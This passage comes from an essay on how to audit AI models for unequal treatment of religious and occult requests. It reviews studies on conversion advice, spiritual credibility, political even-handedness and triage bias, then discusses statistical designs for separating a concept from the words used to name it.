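The reversal doesn't remove the effect of connotation, however. If "Jehovah's Witness" has a bad reputation in a model's training text, the model will probably be less supportive of joining and more supportive of leaving, and both count towards a. Real differences between religions also remain, since some don't accept new members and some shun people who leave. An auditor can't tell from the reversal whether a model is responding to a religion's reputation or to a difference that justifies the response.

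All 20 models encouraged joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. The odds that a model encouraged leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it encouraged joining were 67% lower. The average for Buddhism was roughly neutral, but only because models disagreed. Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 strongly disfavoured it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it.

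The researchers also split up the variance in the ratings.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Religion the user would join | 17.9% |
| Religion the user would leave | 12.3% |
| Which model answered | 14.8% |
| Models treating particular religions differently | 21.1% |
| Everything else | 34.0% |

The last row combines chance with any effect specific to a pairing, because the split has no separate row for such effects. For example, a model might treat Sikhism as a better fit for a former Hindu than for a former atheist.

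Some of the main findings result partly from how the measures are defined. The asymmetry formula uses absolute values, so random variation alone would give any model a score above zero. Each answer also counts once towards joining one religion and once towards leaving another, so the 14 values of J_r − L_r always add up to zero. If one religion is favoured, another must be disfavoured, and "favoured" only means relative to the other 13.

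The unanimous results are much better evidence. If each model leaned one way or the other at random, all 20 would lean the same way on a given religion roughly once in 500,000 tries. But the models aren't fully independent, because they were trained on overlapping text. GPT 5.4 also rated all of their answers, so a quirk in how it rates answers about Jehovah's Witnesses would appear in all 20 results. Six people checked 28 of the ratings and mostly agreed with them, but 28 answers are too few to check the judge separately for each religion. The researchers also picked four answers at each of the seven ratings, and raters agree more easily on such a spread than on a typical batch of lukewarm answers.

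A test of other phrasings covered three models and four affiliations. In these phrasings, the user had already decided, had never been very attached to the old religion, or had a supportive family. The ratings changed, but the religions mostly kept their relative positions, so it is unlikely that one odd template produced the pattern. However, as with a paraphrase baseline, rewording the text around a label does not change the label's connotation.

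Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the asymmetries bias. They take no position on whether a model should encourage or question a conversion, and point out that a model may be responding to what a religion demands of its members. One of GPT 5.4's answers warned a Protestant about joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and listed shunning and limited openness to dissent among the possible drawbacks. If those drawbacks are real, and the model would raise similar ones for any religion that has them, the low rating isn't evidence of prejudice. Checking this would require an independent measure of each conversion's drawbacks, which the audit didn't have.

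The paper isn't entirely consistent about this, since its conclusion calls current behaviour "unsatisfactory" in the same sentence that says the ideal behaviour isn't clear. Press coverage left out this caution, and Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reported a "strong positive bias toward Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism."

The same university consortium also measured how often models bring up religion unprompted, using 150 everyday questions about subjects such as grief and marriage that didn't mention religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that models brought it up in about 8% of answers on average. According to Axios, Americans in the consortium's survey expected religion to come up 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the topic. A matched-prompt audit that names a religion in every prompt would miss this kind of omission. Neither study provides much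 evidence about spells. The conversion audit had no pagan category, and *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*, an article on the pagan news site The Wild Hunt, notes that the omission study didn't evaluate whether models represent pagan traditions fairly or at all.

### Spiritual claims from different speakers

Guan tested how credible six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate different sources on spiritual matters. The first experiment used two passages of empty New Age prose, one of which describes the cosmos as "an interface between faith and empathy". Each prompt attributed a passage to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader, and the model rated the passage's credibility from 1 to 7. Guan then kept the sentence structure but replaced the New Age vocabulary with physics terms, so "faith and empathy" became "entropy and symmetry".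 Each model answered both as itself and in the role of 301 people from an earlier human study, giving 12 sets of results.

The people had found the New Age passages more credible from the physicist (4.34) than from the spiritual leader (3.69). The models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of the 12 sets and rated the two speakers about equally in the others. With the physics wording, they preferred the physicist in ten sets. Most of the change came from the spiritual leader's ratings, which fell by 0.40 to 4.60 points, whereas the physicist's never rose by more than 0.89.

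This design has an advantage over swapping a single word. Both speakers said exactly the same thing, so a general distrust of strange vocabulary would lower both ratings and have little effect on the difference between them. The speakers' names also differed, and "Saul" may sound more religious than "Edward". That could affect which speaker scored higher, but it doesn't explain the switch well, because the names stayed the same.

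The main weakness is that each wording had only two passages. When the models answered as themselves, they saw four prompts per wording, repeated 301 times, and two of the models gave each prompt the same rating every time. Repeating the prompts cannot show whether a third passage would give the same result. The earlier study also didn't show people the physics versions, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to the change of vocabulary.

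In another experiment, people, and models playing those people, stated their confidence in a scientific or religious belief. They then imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief had been asked how it works and had replied either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery". On a seven-point scale, people's confidence in religious beliefs fell by about 0.6 points after either reply, while their confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 1.00 after "unknown" and 1.13 after "mystery". After "mystery", the models' confidence in religious beliefs barely changed (−0.25 to +0.09 points), but their confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points.

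Guan's main measure was an interaction: how much more damage "mystery" does than "unknown" in science, minus the same difference for religion. It was 0.10 for people, which is within the margin of error, and between 0.40 and 0.94 for the models playing them. Whether a mystery is acceptable seems to depend more on the domain for the models than for people.

But "mystery" may mean different things in the two settings. In Christian theology, a mystery is a truth that believers accept without fully understanding it, so a religious expert who says "It's a mystery" may be restating doctrine, while a physicist who says it sounds more like they're giving up. When the models answered as themselves, the interaction shrank to between 0.12 and 0.42, but their confidence in the religious beliefs started so low that it couldn't fall much further.

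The last experiment is set in an invented village, Harrow, which, like the invented religion in the hiring experiments, has no reputation that could affect the results. Two men forecast the state of the river every week. One is right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. The model then rates, from 0 to 100, how likely an explanation of a local event is when one of them endorses it. The experiment used eight events, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation. For example, a summer fever either starts in the goat pens or comes from the spirits of a burial ground.

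The table shows how many points higher the models rated an explanation when it came from the better forecaster. For the last two columns, the prompt told the model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knew the spirits were real.

| Model | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, spirits assumed | Spiritual cause, spirits assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
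| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

In the original version, the models rated spiritual explanations that nobody endorsed at 7 or less on average. The forecaster's record might therefore have made no difference because the models had already ruled out spirits. Under the assumption that spirits exist, those ratings rose to between 26 and 63. The gap then disappeared in Qwen but remained in Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and, more weakly, DeepSeek. Guan collected only one response per prompt for most of these results, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

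Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. When he credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, every model gave his record less weight on natural causes, by roughly 5 to 18 points. None gave it much more weight on spiritual causes. The spirit might have reduced his credibility because it was spiritual or because nobody could check it, so Guan added a version in which the forecaster credited intuition. Intuition reduced his credibility less than the spirit did in Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but about as much or more in Haiku and Qwen, which suggests that those two were mostly reacting to a method that nobody could check. An auditor could use a similar control for spells by asking for a secular affirmation, such as "You will heal quickly", which also promises a result but belongs to no religion.

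### Opposing political positions

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test uses a much larger set of prompts, with 1,350 pairs across 150 political topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A grader model compares the two answers in each pair for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

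In the first published results, from November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since said that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity.

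Anthropic lists several limits of the test, which mostly covers American politics, uses one short prompt at a time, weights every topic equally, and was graded by a Claude model. That model agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded for even-handedness, while people doing a similar task agreed on only 85%. The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes a specific disagreement, in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair where one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

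The prompts in a pair take opposing positions, and one position may have better evidence than the other. This matters less for persuasive essays, which can be equally good even if the facts mostly favour one side, because each user asked for one side's case. But if two users ask a model to evaluate the evidence for opposing claims, and one claim has much better support, equally strong answers would mislead at least one of them. Anthropic wants its models to be factually accurate as well as even-handed, and these goals can conflict on such questions. A single average over all nine kinds of task doesn't show where equal answers were appropriate.

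The measure closest to a caveat rate is the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views, which was 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5. These overall rates don't show whether a model qualified its arguments for one party more often than its arguments for the other. An auditor comparing prayers with spells would need a separate rate for each.

### When should the answers differ?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues complained that many bias tests include no description of what a good model would do. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, now provides one for some spiritual requests. If a user asks what a tarot card means, the model can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The context makes it clear that the answer is about the practice of tarot, and the user can always ask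 separately whether tarot works.

The same reasoning covers prayers and spells. Someone who asks for either hasn't asked whether it works, so honesty doesn't require a disclaimer. The passage does call for care where an answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine, but mostly to avoid the harm rather than for the sake of honesty. A spell or a prayer for a friend about to have surgery comes close to that exception, and a model might apply the exception to one and not the other.

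This document describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. Auditors can still test the models against it. An auditor could take equal treatment to mean giving the same answer to both requests, applying the same rule to different facts, or showing both users the same respect.

The same-answer standard is the easiest to test, since an auditor only has to compare two caveat rates. It works well when nothing relevant differs between the requests. Otherwise, a model could satisfy it by leaving out a warning that somebody needed.

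The same-rule standard allows answers to differ if the relevant facts differ. Askell and colleagues list considerations that could serve as the rule, including how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, whether the person has consented, and how vulnerable they are. None of these depends on which tradition a request comes from, so such a rule would treat the two requests in each row below alike.

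| Possible harm | Religious request | Occult request |
|---|---|---|
| None apparent | A prayer to read to a friend before surgery | A rhyme about healing light to read to her |
| Physical injury | A prayer with a three-day fast before surgery | A spell with a herbal drink before surgery |
| Giving up treatment | A prayer to say instead of having surgery | A spell to cast instead of having surgery |
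| Intimidation | A prayer for an ex-husband's death, to post to him | A curse on an ex-husband, to post to him |
| Fraud | A paid prayer with a guaranteed cure | A paid spell with a guaranteed cure |

An auditor who compared a prompt for a "prayer" with one for a "curse" would be comparing a kind request with an unkind one, so more caveats on the curse would not be evidence of unequal treatment. Prayers can also be hostile, as in Psalm 109, which asks that an enemy's "days be few". A person who received that from a former spouse might reasonably feel threatened.

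A consistent rule can still affect one group more than another. If a model warns whenever a text promises a cure, spells would get more warnings than prayers, because spells more often command a result. An auditor can check whether the model follows this rule by asking for a Christian declaration of healing, such as "By faith, you are healed". If the model doesn't warn, the rule doesn't explain the gap in warnings. If it does, the auditor can still question the rule, since phrasing a harmless rhyme as a command doesn't make it dangerous.

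Guan's village shows how one rule can lead models to treat natural and spiritual claims differently. Guan's accurate river forecasts are weak evidence that he understands fevers, and arguably even weaker evidence that he knows what spirits do. Models that give his record less weight on spirits may therefore be judging all testimony by its relevance. They also trust him less about goat pens after he credits a spirit. This is harder to assess, because his record is the same but his explanation might be a reason to doubt his judgment.

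The same-respect standard is about how a model treats the person asking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Catholic who felt drawn to Buddhism that many people "romanticize Buddhism" and asked whether their dissatisfaction might have other sources. These may be fair points, but an auditor should check whether a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism would get a similar response. The standard allows warnings, so a model can tell someone who asks for a spell not to drink herbal tea before an anaesthetic, as long as it writes the spell as carefully as it would write a prayer.

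Counting caveats wouldn't detect a jokey spell about newts and cauldrons, so an auditor could also ask Christian and pagan readers whether each answer is a serious response to the request. They may disagree, and the pagan readers will usually be better judges of whether a spell reads like a parody.

Under all three standards, the harmless texts in the table's first row should get the same treatment. A model that often warned about the spell and rarely about the prayer would fail the same-answer and same-rule standards, and probably the respect standard too. The standards differ mainly on the other rows, where giving the same answer isn't always right.

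### How people word these requests

The example prompts about surgery are short and plain, but real requests for occult help often aren't. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, studied people who use the Chinese model DeepSeek for fortune-telling. They analysed 232 posts and 23,340 comments from Xiaohongshu, a social media platform, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners.

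Many of the prompts tell the model to act as an expert. One typical prompt asks for a "top-tier" master of *Bazi*, a form of fortune-telling based on the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth. The prompt gives those details and tells the model to "strictly follow" *Bazi* theory. Another combines *Bazi* with tarot, astrology and the *Yijing*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and asks for a profile of each of the user's past lives.

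These instructions make it very clear that the user wants an answer within the practice, so by the tarot passage's reasoning, a disclaimer is even less necessary than it is for a bare request. An audit that uses only bare requests might therefore overstate how many caveats users who give these instructions get, or understate the number if a model becomes more cautious when told to act as a fortune-teller.

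Li and colleagues found that people often copy prompt wording from each other. In most categories, between 10% and 25% of comments asked for prompts, shared them or discussed them. A few templates may therefore account for much of real use, so an auditor who wants to know what users experience should give those templates more weight than prompts she wrote herself.

People also choose their words to avoid connotations. The platform often flags explicit terms like "fortune telling" as superstition, so users write *xuanxue* instead. The word is the name of an old school of philosophy, but people now use it for all sorts of mystical practices. The researchers searched for posts with that word, so they probably missed people who describe the same activity in other ways.

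Apart from general fortune readings and a miscellaneous category, the largest groups of comments were about love (3,411) and about jobs, study and exams (3,195). Only 910, or about 4%, were about health, pregnancy or periods. A caveat would be useful in some of these cases, since someone who consults a hexagram to find out if she is pregnant might put off taking a test. An audit built around surgery covers a small part of what people ask about, though it may be the part where a mistake matters most.

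Tarot readers word their requests differently again. Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed 12 people in North America who use AI in their readings. Most drew the cards themselves, told the model which ones they had, and asked how the cards fitted together or what they meant for a particular question. Some asked for three different interpretations, or asked what they might be overlooking. One, who described ChatGPT as "a little bit of a yes man", specifically asked it about blind spots. An answer with no criticism would not respect what such a user asked for.

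These requests also go further than the example in Claude's constitution, which is about explaining what a tarot card traditionally means. Telling someone what her cards suggest about leaving her husband is closer to personal advice, and the model may have good reason to add something that isn't about tarot. Her request is better compared with a Christian's request for a prayer for guidance about leaving her husband than with a question about what a rosary is for.

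Neither study counted caveats, and both covered people who had chosen to use AI for divination. Prock and colleagues had trouble recruiting because many tarot forums object to AI, so their 12 readers are probably more positive about it than most tarot readers. An auditor could still use their descriptions and the Chinese templates to write more realistic occult prompts. To build fair pairs, she would also need a similar collection of the ways people ask models for prayers.

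## How can an audit separate a concept from the words used for it?

An auditor can rebuild the prayer/spell audit in steps, each of which rules out one explanation for the gap in caveats. Each step also creates a new problem, so the best design depends on what she wants to claim.

An auditor should write the claim down before sending any prompts. "The model is biased against the occult" is too vague to test. A better version is that, when users ask for something harmless to read to a friend, this model adds caveats more often to occult texts than to Christian ones, on average over the words people use for those texts. This specifies the model, the outcome, the kind of request and the set of words, which here is people's ordinary wording. If she wants to measure the concept's effect when the wording is comparable, she has to state that in the claim and use a different comparison.

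Writing the claim first stops the auditor from picking whichever result looks most interesting, but it also narrows the finding, which won't cover tarot readings or curses.

### Why one word per concept isn't enough

In an invented example, a model's caveat rates average 10% over religious words and 30% over occult words, with a standard deviation of 15 points among the words in each group. Rates can't fall below zero, so most religious words would have very low rates and a few, perhaps "exorcism", would have high ones.

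If the auditor picks one word from each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(15² + 15²) ≈ 21 points

which is larger than the 20-point gap she is trying to measure. The number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so repeating the prompts can't reduce it. With n words per group, the standard error is

15 · √(2/n)

or about 6 points for twelve words per group. The 95% interval around the 20-point gap then runs from roughly 7 to 33 points.

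The formula leaves out the randomness in the model's answers, but with 20 answers for each of the 24 words, including it raises the standard error only to about 7. She still needs more than one answer per prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who generate a single answer per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

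Psychologists have known about this problem since Clark (1973) described it in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers would test a few nouns and a few verbs on many people, then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Their statistics treated the people, but not the words, as a sample from a larger population. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been.

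The invented audit would be one of the extreme cases. If both groups of words averaged 20%, an auditor who sent 1,000 copies each of one religious prompt and one occult prompt would still find a statistically significant gap almost nine times in ten. The gap would reflect a real difference between her two words, but she would be wrong to attribute it to religion and the occult.

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) extends the argument to tasks, research sites and anything else researchers want to generalise over. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies it to tests of language models. Using a very large number of prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Tonneau and colleagues compared demographic cues using 14.8 million prompts, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), and the conclusions still depended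 on the kind of cue.

Some audits now use several words per group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names for each combination of race and gender and repeats its analysis with each name left out in turn, which shows whether one odd name produces a result. Five names is still a small sample. With the invented spread of 15 points, the standard error for five words per group would be about 9.5.

One good objection to treating words as a random sample is that researchers usually choose them carefully. In a 1999 reply to Clark, summarised by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that matching the words across conditions removes much of the error. If the auditor pairs each religious word with a similar occult one, and the paired rates correlate at 0.5, the standard error for twelve pairs falls from 6.1 to 4.3. But she has to show that the pairs are well matched, and "prayer" and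 "spell" are not a well-matched pair.

The other objection, raised against Yarkoni in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), is that nobody can list every possible way to measure a psychological concept, so there is no population to sample from. Nobody has a complete list of occult words either, but the auditor can define a smaller population, such as the nouns in a collection of real requests to chatbots, and draw from it at random. Her claim then covers those nouns. If she writes down the twelve occult words that come to mind, she will probably choose the most stereotypical ones.

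Using more words rules out the explanation that "spell" is peculiar, but not the explanation that occult words share a bad reputation.

### Rating the words and reusing the same nouns

The auditor next rates each word for frequency, register and favourability. Frequency and register can come from a single corpus. For favourability, readers should rate the word inside the request, since "charm" on its own may remind them of good manners. The auditor can then choose two sets of words with overlapping ratings, perhaps by dropping "exorcism" and "hex", but this makes the sets less typical of how people write.

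An auditor can avoid some of the work of matching different nouns for frequency and other meanings by using the same noun in both prompts. For example, "blessing", "invocation", "chant" and "ritual" all go naturally with both "Christian" and "Wiccan".

She also needs charged and plain wording for both concepts, because the effect of the wording can depend on the concept. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) found a similar dependence in a different subject by testing each prompt language with each response language. English responses were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones when the prompt was in English, but about 76 words shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian. A researcher who tested only English prompts would have concluded that models write more in English.

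Some combinations of adjective and noun, such as "Wiccan novena" and "Christian spell", aren't in normal use. Leaving them out is better than sending prompts that no user would write, but it limits the comparison to vocabulary that the traditions share. The adjectives also have connotations of their own.

### Changing two cues separately

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used real emergency department records to write 9,346 patient descriptions, added invented first names, and had five models rate each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The main test changed the patient's gender and first name together, and they also examined the two changes separately.

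For Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the researchers also changed each cue separately. One version changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another changed "Keisha" to "Aaliyah". In the table, a ratio above 1 means that when the rating changed, the model rated the woman as less urgent more often than it rated the man as less urgent.

| Edit | Gemini: ratings changed | Gemini: ratio | DeepSeek: ratings changed | DeepSeek: ratio |
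|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name, gender and age removed from both versions | 0.5% | 1.22 | 11.9% | 1.00 |

The last row is a negative control. Without the name, gender and age, the two versions of a description should be identical, so any difference between their ratings is random. DeepSeek's ratings still differed for 11.9% of pairs, almost as many as when gender and name changed. Young and Matthews count all five models as more sensitive to gender than chance would explain because all five exceeded a 5% threshold, but DeepSeek's flip rate doesn't support that conclusion. For Mistral Small 3.2 and Nemotron 3 Super, ratings differed for more pairs with the details removed than with gender and name swapped.

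The ratio is much better evidence, because random changes should affect women and men equally often. DeepSeek's ratio is 2.15, with a 95% interval of 1.90 to 2.44. The woman was rated less urgent than the man in about 4.4 more pairs per 100 than the reverse. When only the gender term changed, the excess was about 2.4 pairs per 100, so a little over half of the effect appeared without any change of name.

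The rest is harder to assign because the name-only edit replaced one woman's name with another, so it doesn't show what a man's name would do. For a female patient, the missing version would combine a man's name with "female". Without it, the researchers can add the cues in only one order, and the split between them could be different in the other order.

In Gemini, neither cue alone put women at a disadvantage, and Young and Matthews conclude that the bias comes from the combination. That may be right, but they ran Gemini's main test through one hosting service and the separate edits through another. The separate edits produced 28,038 answers per model, exactly enough for three edited versions of 9,346 descriptions, so the original descriptions apparently weren't rerun on the second service. Each edit changed 18% to 19% of Gemini's ratings, regardless of what it altered, and a difference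 between the services could easily cause changes of that size. The DeepSeek runs all used the same service.

The third edit removed the name and gender but kept the age. Age is the same in both versions of a pair, so the model can't use it to work out which patient is the woman. The researchers infer from DeepSeek's ratio of 1.25 after this edit that age accounts for part of the bias. But they seem to have compared the edited description with the original, which still stated the gender, and that alone could produce a ratio above 1.

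An auditor comparing requests for prayers and spells could vary the user's stated religion and the requested text separately, so that a Wiccan also asks for a prayer and a Catholic also asks for a spell. The auditor would need to test all four combinations on the same service, including rerunning the original prompts. The mismatched requests might affect the model's responses simply because they are unusual, as a prompt about a 59-year-old man named Keisha might.

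### Leaving the name out, or inventing one

An audit can use requests that describe a practice without naming it. For example, one user could request four lines to say over a candle, asking the Goddess to watch over a friend during surgery, and another could request the same thing addressed to the Virgin Mary. If the model still responds differently to the two requests, the words "prayer" and "spell" aren't needed to produce the difference.

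If the gap disappears, the result is harder to interpret. As with the plain "Wiccan blessing", the model may not have recognised the request as pagan. The description also turns the spell into a petition, so the caveat may have disappeared because the request no longer involves a claim to heal.

An auditor can invent a practice so that the user wants to do the same thing in both prompts. For example, the auditor could explain that members of the Orvani tradition speak four lines over a glass of water when a friend is ill, then ask for those lines. The auditor would describe the tradition as a religion in one prompt and as a form of witchcraft in the other. The practice, its supposed effect and the real risk are the same in both.

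This improves on the invented Wallonian label in the hiring experiments, which employers compared with familiar religions. Here both prompts contain the same unfamiliar name. If unfamiliarity adds u points to the caveat rate, the religious framing adds r and the occult framing adds o, the gap is

(u + o) − (u + r) = o − r

and u cancels, as long as unfamiliarity has the same effect under both framings. The auditor should use several invented names, since one might happen to sound like something from a fantasy game.

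The word "witchcraft" still has its own connotations, so this design measures the effect of the category label. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the model responds to real practices. A model might also interpret both requests as worldbuilding and omit the caveats it would give a real user.

### Checking the pairs before using them

All these designs depend on well-written prompts. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, published a protocol in October for testing whether models treat Iraq's regional, religious and political communities alike. They registered their hypotheses before testing any model and have no model results yet, but they have tested their rules for writing prompts.

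For pairs of writing requests, the checklist includes these questions:

- Does only one variable change?
- Does the request give enough context and limit the length of the answer?
- Does either version attach an extra trait to a group?
- Does each version sound natural by itself?

Pairs that measure refusals must also pass a legitimacy test. A reviewer reads the request with any mention of the group removed and must be certain that a well-behaved model would answer it. The request must also be equally legitimate for both groups. A request for something to read to a friend before surgery passes, but a request for a psalm or a curse to frighten a former husband fails.

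The reviewers found problems that led to further rules. One rule forbids asking one community about something it keeps secret while asking another about something it publishes. An auditor could break this rule by comparing questions about Catholic baptism with questions about initiation into a closed coven.

Another rule forbids prompts that mention the quality under test, such as balance or respect. *EQUITRIAGE* shows that such a mention can change the results. When Young and Matthews told the models not to let demographics influence their judgment, the share of ratings that changed with the patient's gender and name rose from 12.7% to 34.3% in Mistral Small 3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% in GPT-4.1 Nano. In Gemini it stayed at 11.7%.

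Swapping a mostly Arab Iraqi province for one in the Kurdish region is a compound treatment, because it changes ethnicity as well as region. Alseelawi and Aljumaily kept such pairs but relabelled the variable "ethno-regional", and planned new pairs within one region to measure the effect of province alone. An auditor comparing "prayer" with "spell" can similarly report the gap as the combined effect of a practice and its usual name.

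The first draft of the test bank had 58 items in 25 groups. Alseelawi accepted one group and marked the other 24 for correction. Aljumaily reviewed all 25 groups without seeing those verdicts, accepted four, marked 20 for correction and rejected one. Three prompts told the model to do what the test was meant to observe, for example by asking for "the same depth and style".

The reviewers agreed on 19 of the 25 verdicts, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because both put nearly every group in the same category. They agreed perfectly on several structural checks, such as whether a decisive sentence was still a generic placeholder. They agreed only 47% of the time on whether a prompt sounded natural, so an auditor shouldn't leave that judgment to one person. They also disagreed about whether naming a sect can itself make a request less legitimate, which is similar to the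 dispute over whether "spell" changes what a user is asking for.

The prayer/spell pair would probably pass most of the checklist because it changes only one word and both requests are legitimate and sound natural. The checklist has no question about how common the words are or how favourably people view them. A strict reviewer might object that "spell" combines two attributes, a defect the review found in one group. Apart from that objection, the checklist detects badly written pairs but misses well-written ones whose words have different connotations.

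*Qistas* treats register as a separate factor. Between 40% and 50% of its templates are meant to appear in both Standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic, partly because an earlier benchmark by the same researchers found that a family of models refused harmless questions about dialect. One registered hypothesis is that gaps in refusals between groups are larger in dialect. In the first draft, all five dialect versions were placeholders. The bank has since grown to 73 groups, and 30 of them have a real dialect version.

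Even the planned bank can detect only large differences in refusals. It will have 50 refusal pairs, but only pairs in which a model answers one version and refuses the other are evidence of a preference. With 15 such pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if it is at least 84 to 16. Detecting a 3-to-1 preference would take about 30 such pairs. The researchers will also require each result to appear in two complete runs. Both runs use the same prompts, so the second helps check whether a result is due to randomness in the model's responses, but not whether it depends on the choice of prompts.

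### Positive and negative controls

A negative control is an edit that shouldn't affect caveats, such as changing "wedding toast" to "wedding speech" in a request. A large gap between the two versions would mean that the audit picks up irrelevant wording changes. The paraphrase baseline is one kind of negative control.

A positive control is an edit that should have an effect. For example, adding a herbal drink to both the prayer and the spell should raise the caveat rate. If it doesn't, the auditor can't learn much from finding no gap elsewhere. An auditor can also use materials from an earlier study as a positive control. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities, and they also reran the charitable-aid prompts behind the reversal they were testing and reproduced its direction.

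An auditor can find out how small a gap the audit can detect by adding caveats to 5%, 10% and 20% of a copy of the answers and checking which of these differences her analysis finds. These graded positive controls test the counting and the statistics, but not whether the prompts bring out the behaviour.

### A model for all the words at once

With many words and several templates, the auditor can analyse everything together in a mixed model, a regression that treats some influences as random draws from a population. Let p be the probability of a caveat when word j appears in template k. Then

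log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁·Conceptⱼ + β₂·Frequencyⱼ + β₃·Registerⱼ + β₄·Favourabilityⱼ + uⱼ + vₖ + wₖ·Conceptⱼ

Concept is 1 for occult words and 0 for religious ones. Frequency is on a logarithmic scale, and register and favourability come from the readers' ratings or the corpus measures. The random effect uⱼ is the part of a word's effect that these predictors don't explain, and vₖ is a template's general tendency to produce caveats. The term wₖ lets the gap between concepts vary by template.

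The left side of the equation is the log-odds of a caveat, because a caveat is either present or absent. A rise from 10% to 30% is an increase of 1.35 in log-odds. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends logistic models for such outcomes. He also advises researchers to keep measures such as word frequency as numbers instead of sorting words into "rare" and "common". The auditor should convert the results back into percentage points so that readers can understand them.

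*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests letting the effect of a condition vary across items when each item appears under more than one condition. Here each template appears with both concepts, so the term wₖ lets the effect of concept vary by template. Words have no such term because each word belongs to only one concept.

The size of a gap can depend heavily on the situation. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek had 91 changes against women and 10 against men for chest pain, a ratio of about 9, but the ratio for psychiatric complaints was 1.45. If the invented 20-point gap varied across situations with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for twelve words per group and eight situations would rise from 6.1 to about 7.1.

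The equation looks as if it isolates the concept in β₁, but three things can go wrong.

The most familiar is collinearity, which means that the predictors are so closely related that the data can't separate their effects. If concept and favourability correlate at r, and favourability explains little of the spread within each group, the standard error of the concept effect grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

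With r = 0.5, the 6.1 points become 7.1. With r = 0.9, they become 14, and the interval around a 20-point gap runs from about −9 to 49. The auditor would then need about 63 words per group to restore the original precision, and there may not be that many occult words in common use.

The model can also fill in combinations of group and rating that never occur in the data. If readers rate every religious word between 5 and 7 for favourability and every occult word between 2 and 4, the software will still estimate the gap between equally favourable words by extending a straight line into a range where one group has no words. It may not give a warning. Plotting the ratings by group quickly shows whether the groups overlap.

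If a bad reputation is part of what makes a practice occult, adjusting for favourability removes part of what the auditor wants to measure. If the gap is 20 points before adjustment and 6 after, the 14 points removed could be the unequal treatment that pagan users complain about. The adjusted comparison also depends heavily on the few occult words that readers like, such as "charm".

Adjusting for word frequency is safer than adjusting for favourability, because few people would call a reaction to rare words religious discrimination. For favourability, the auditor should report the gap with and without the adjustment and explain that the two figures measure different things.

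### Which design supports which claim

The claims below assume that the gap is clearly larger than chance and that negative controls show no similar gap. They apply to the model, templates and outcome tested.

| Design | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One pair of prompts, repeated many times | The model adds caveats more often to this text than to that one. |
| One pair of words in many templates | Asking for a "spell" instead of a "prayer" raises the caveat rate across requests of this kind. |
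| Many words per concept | Requests using occult words get more caveats on average than requests using religious words. |
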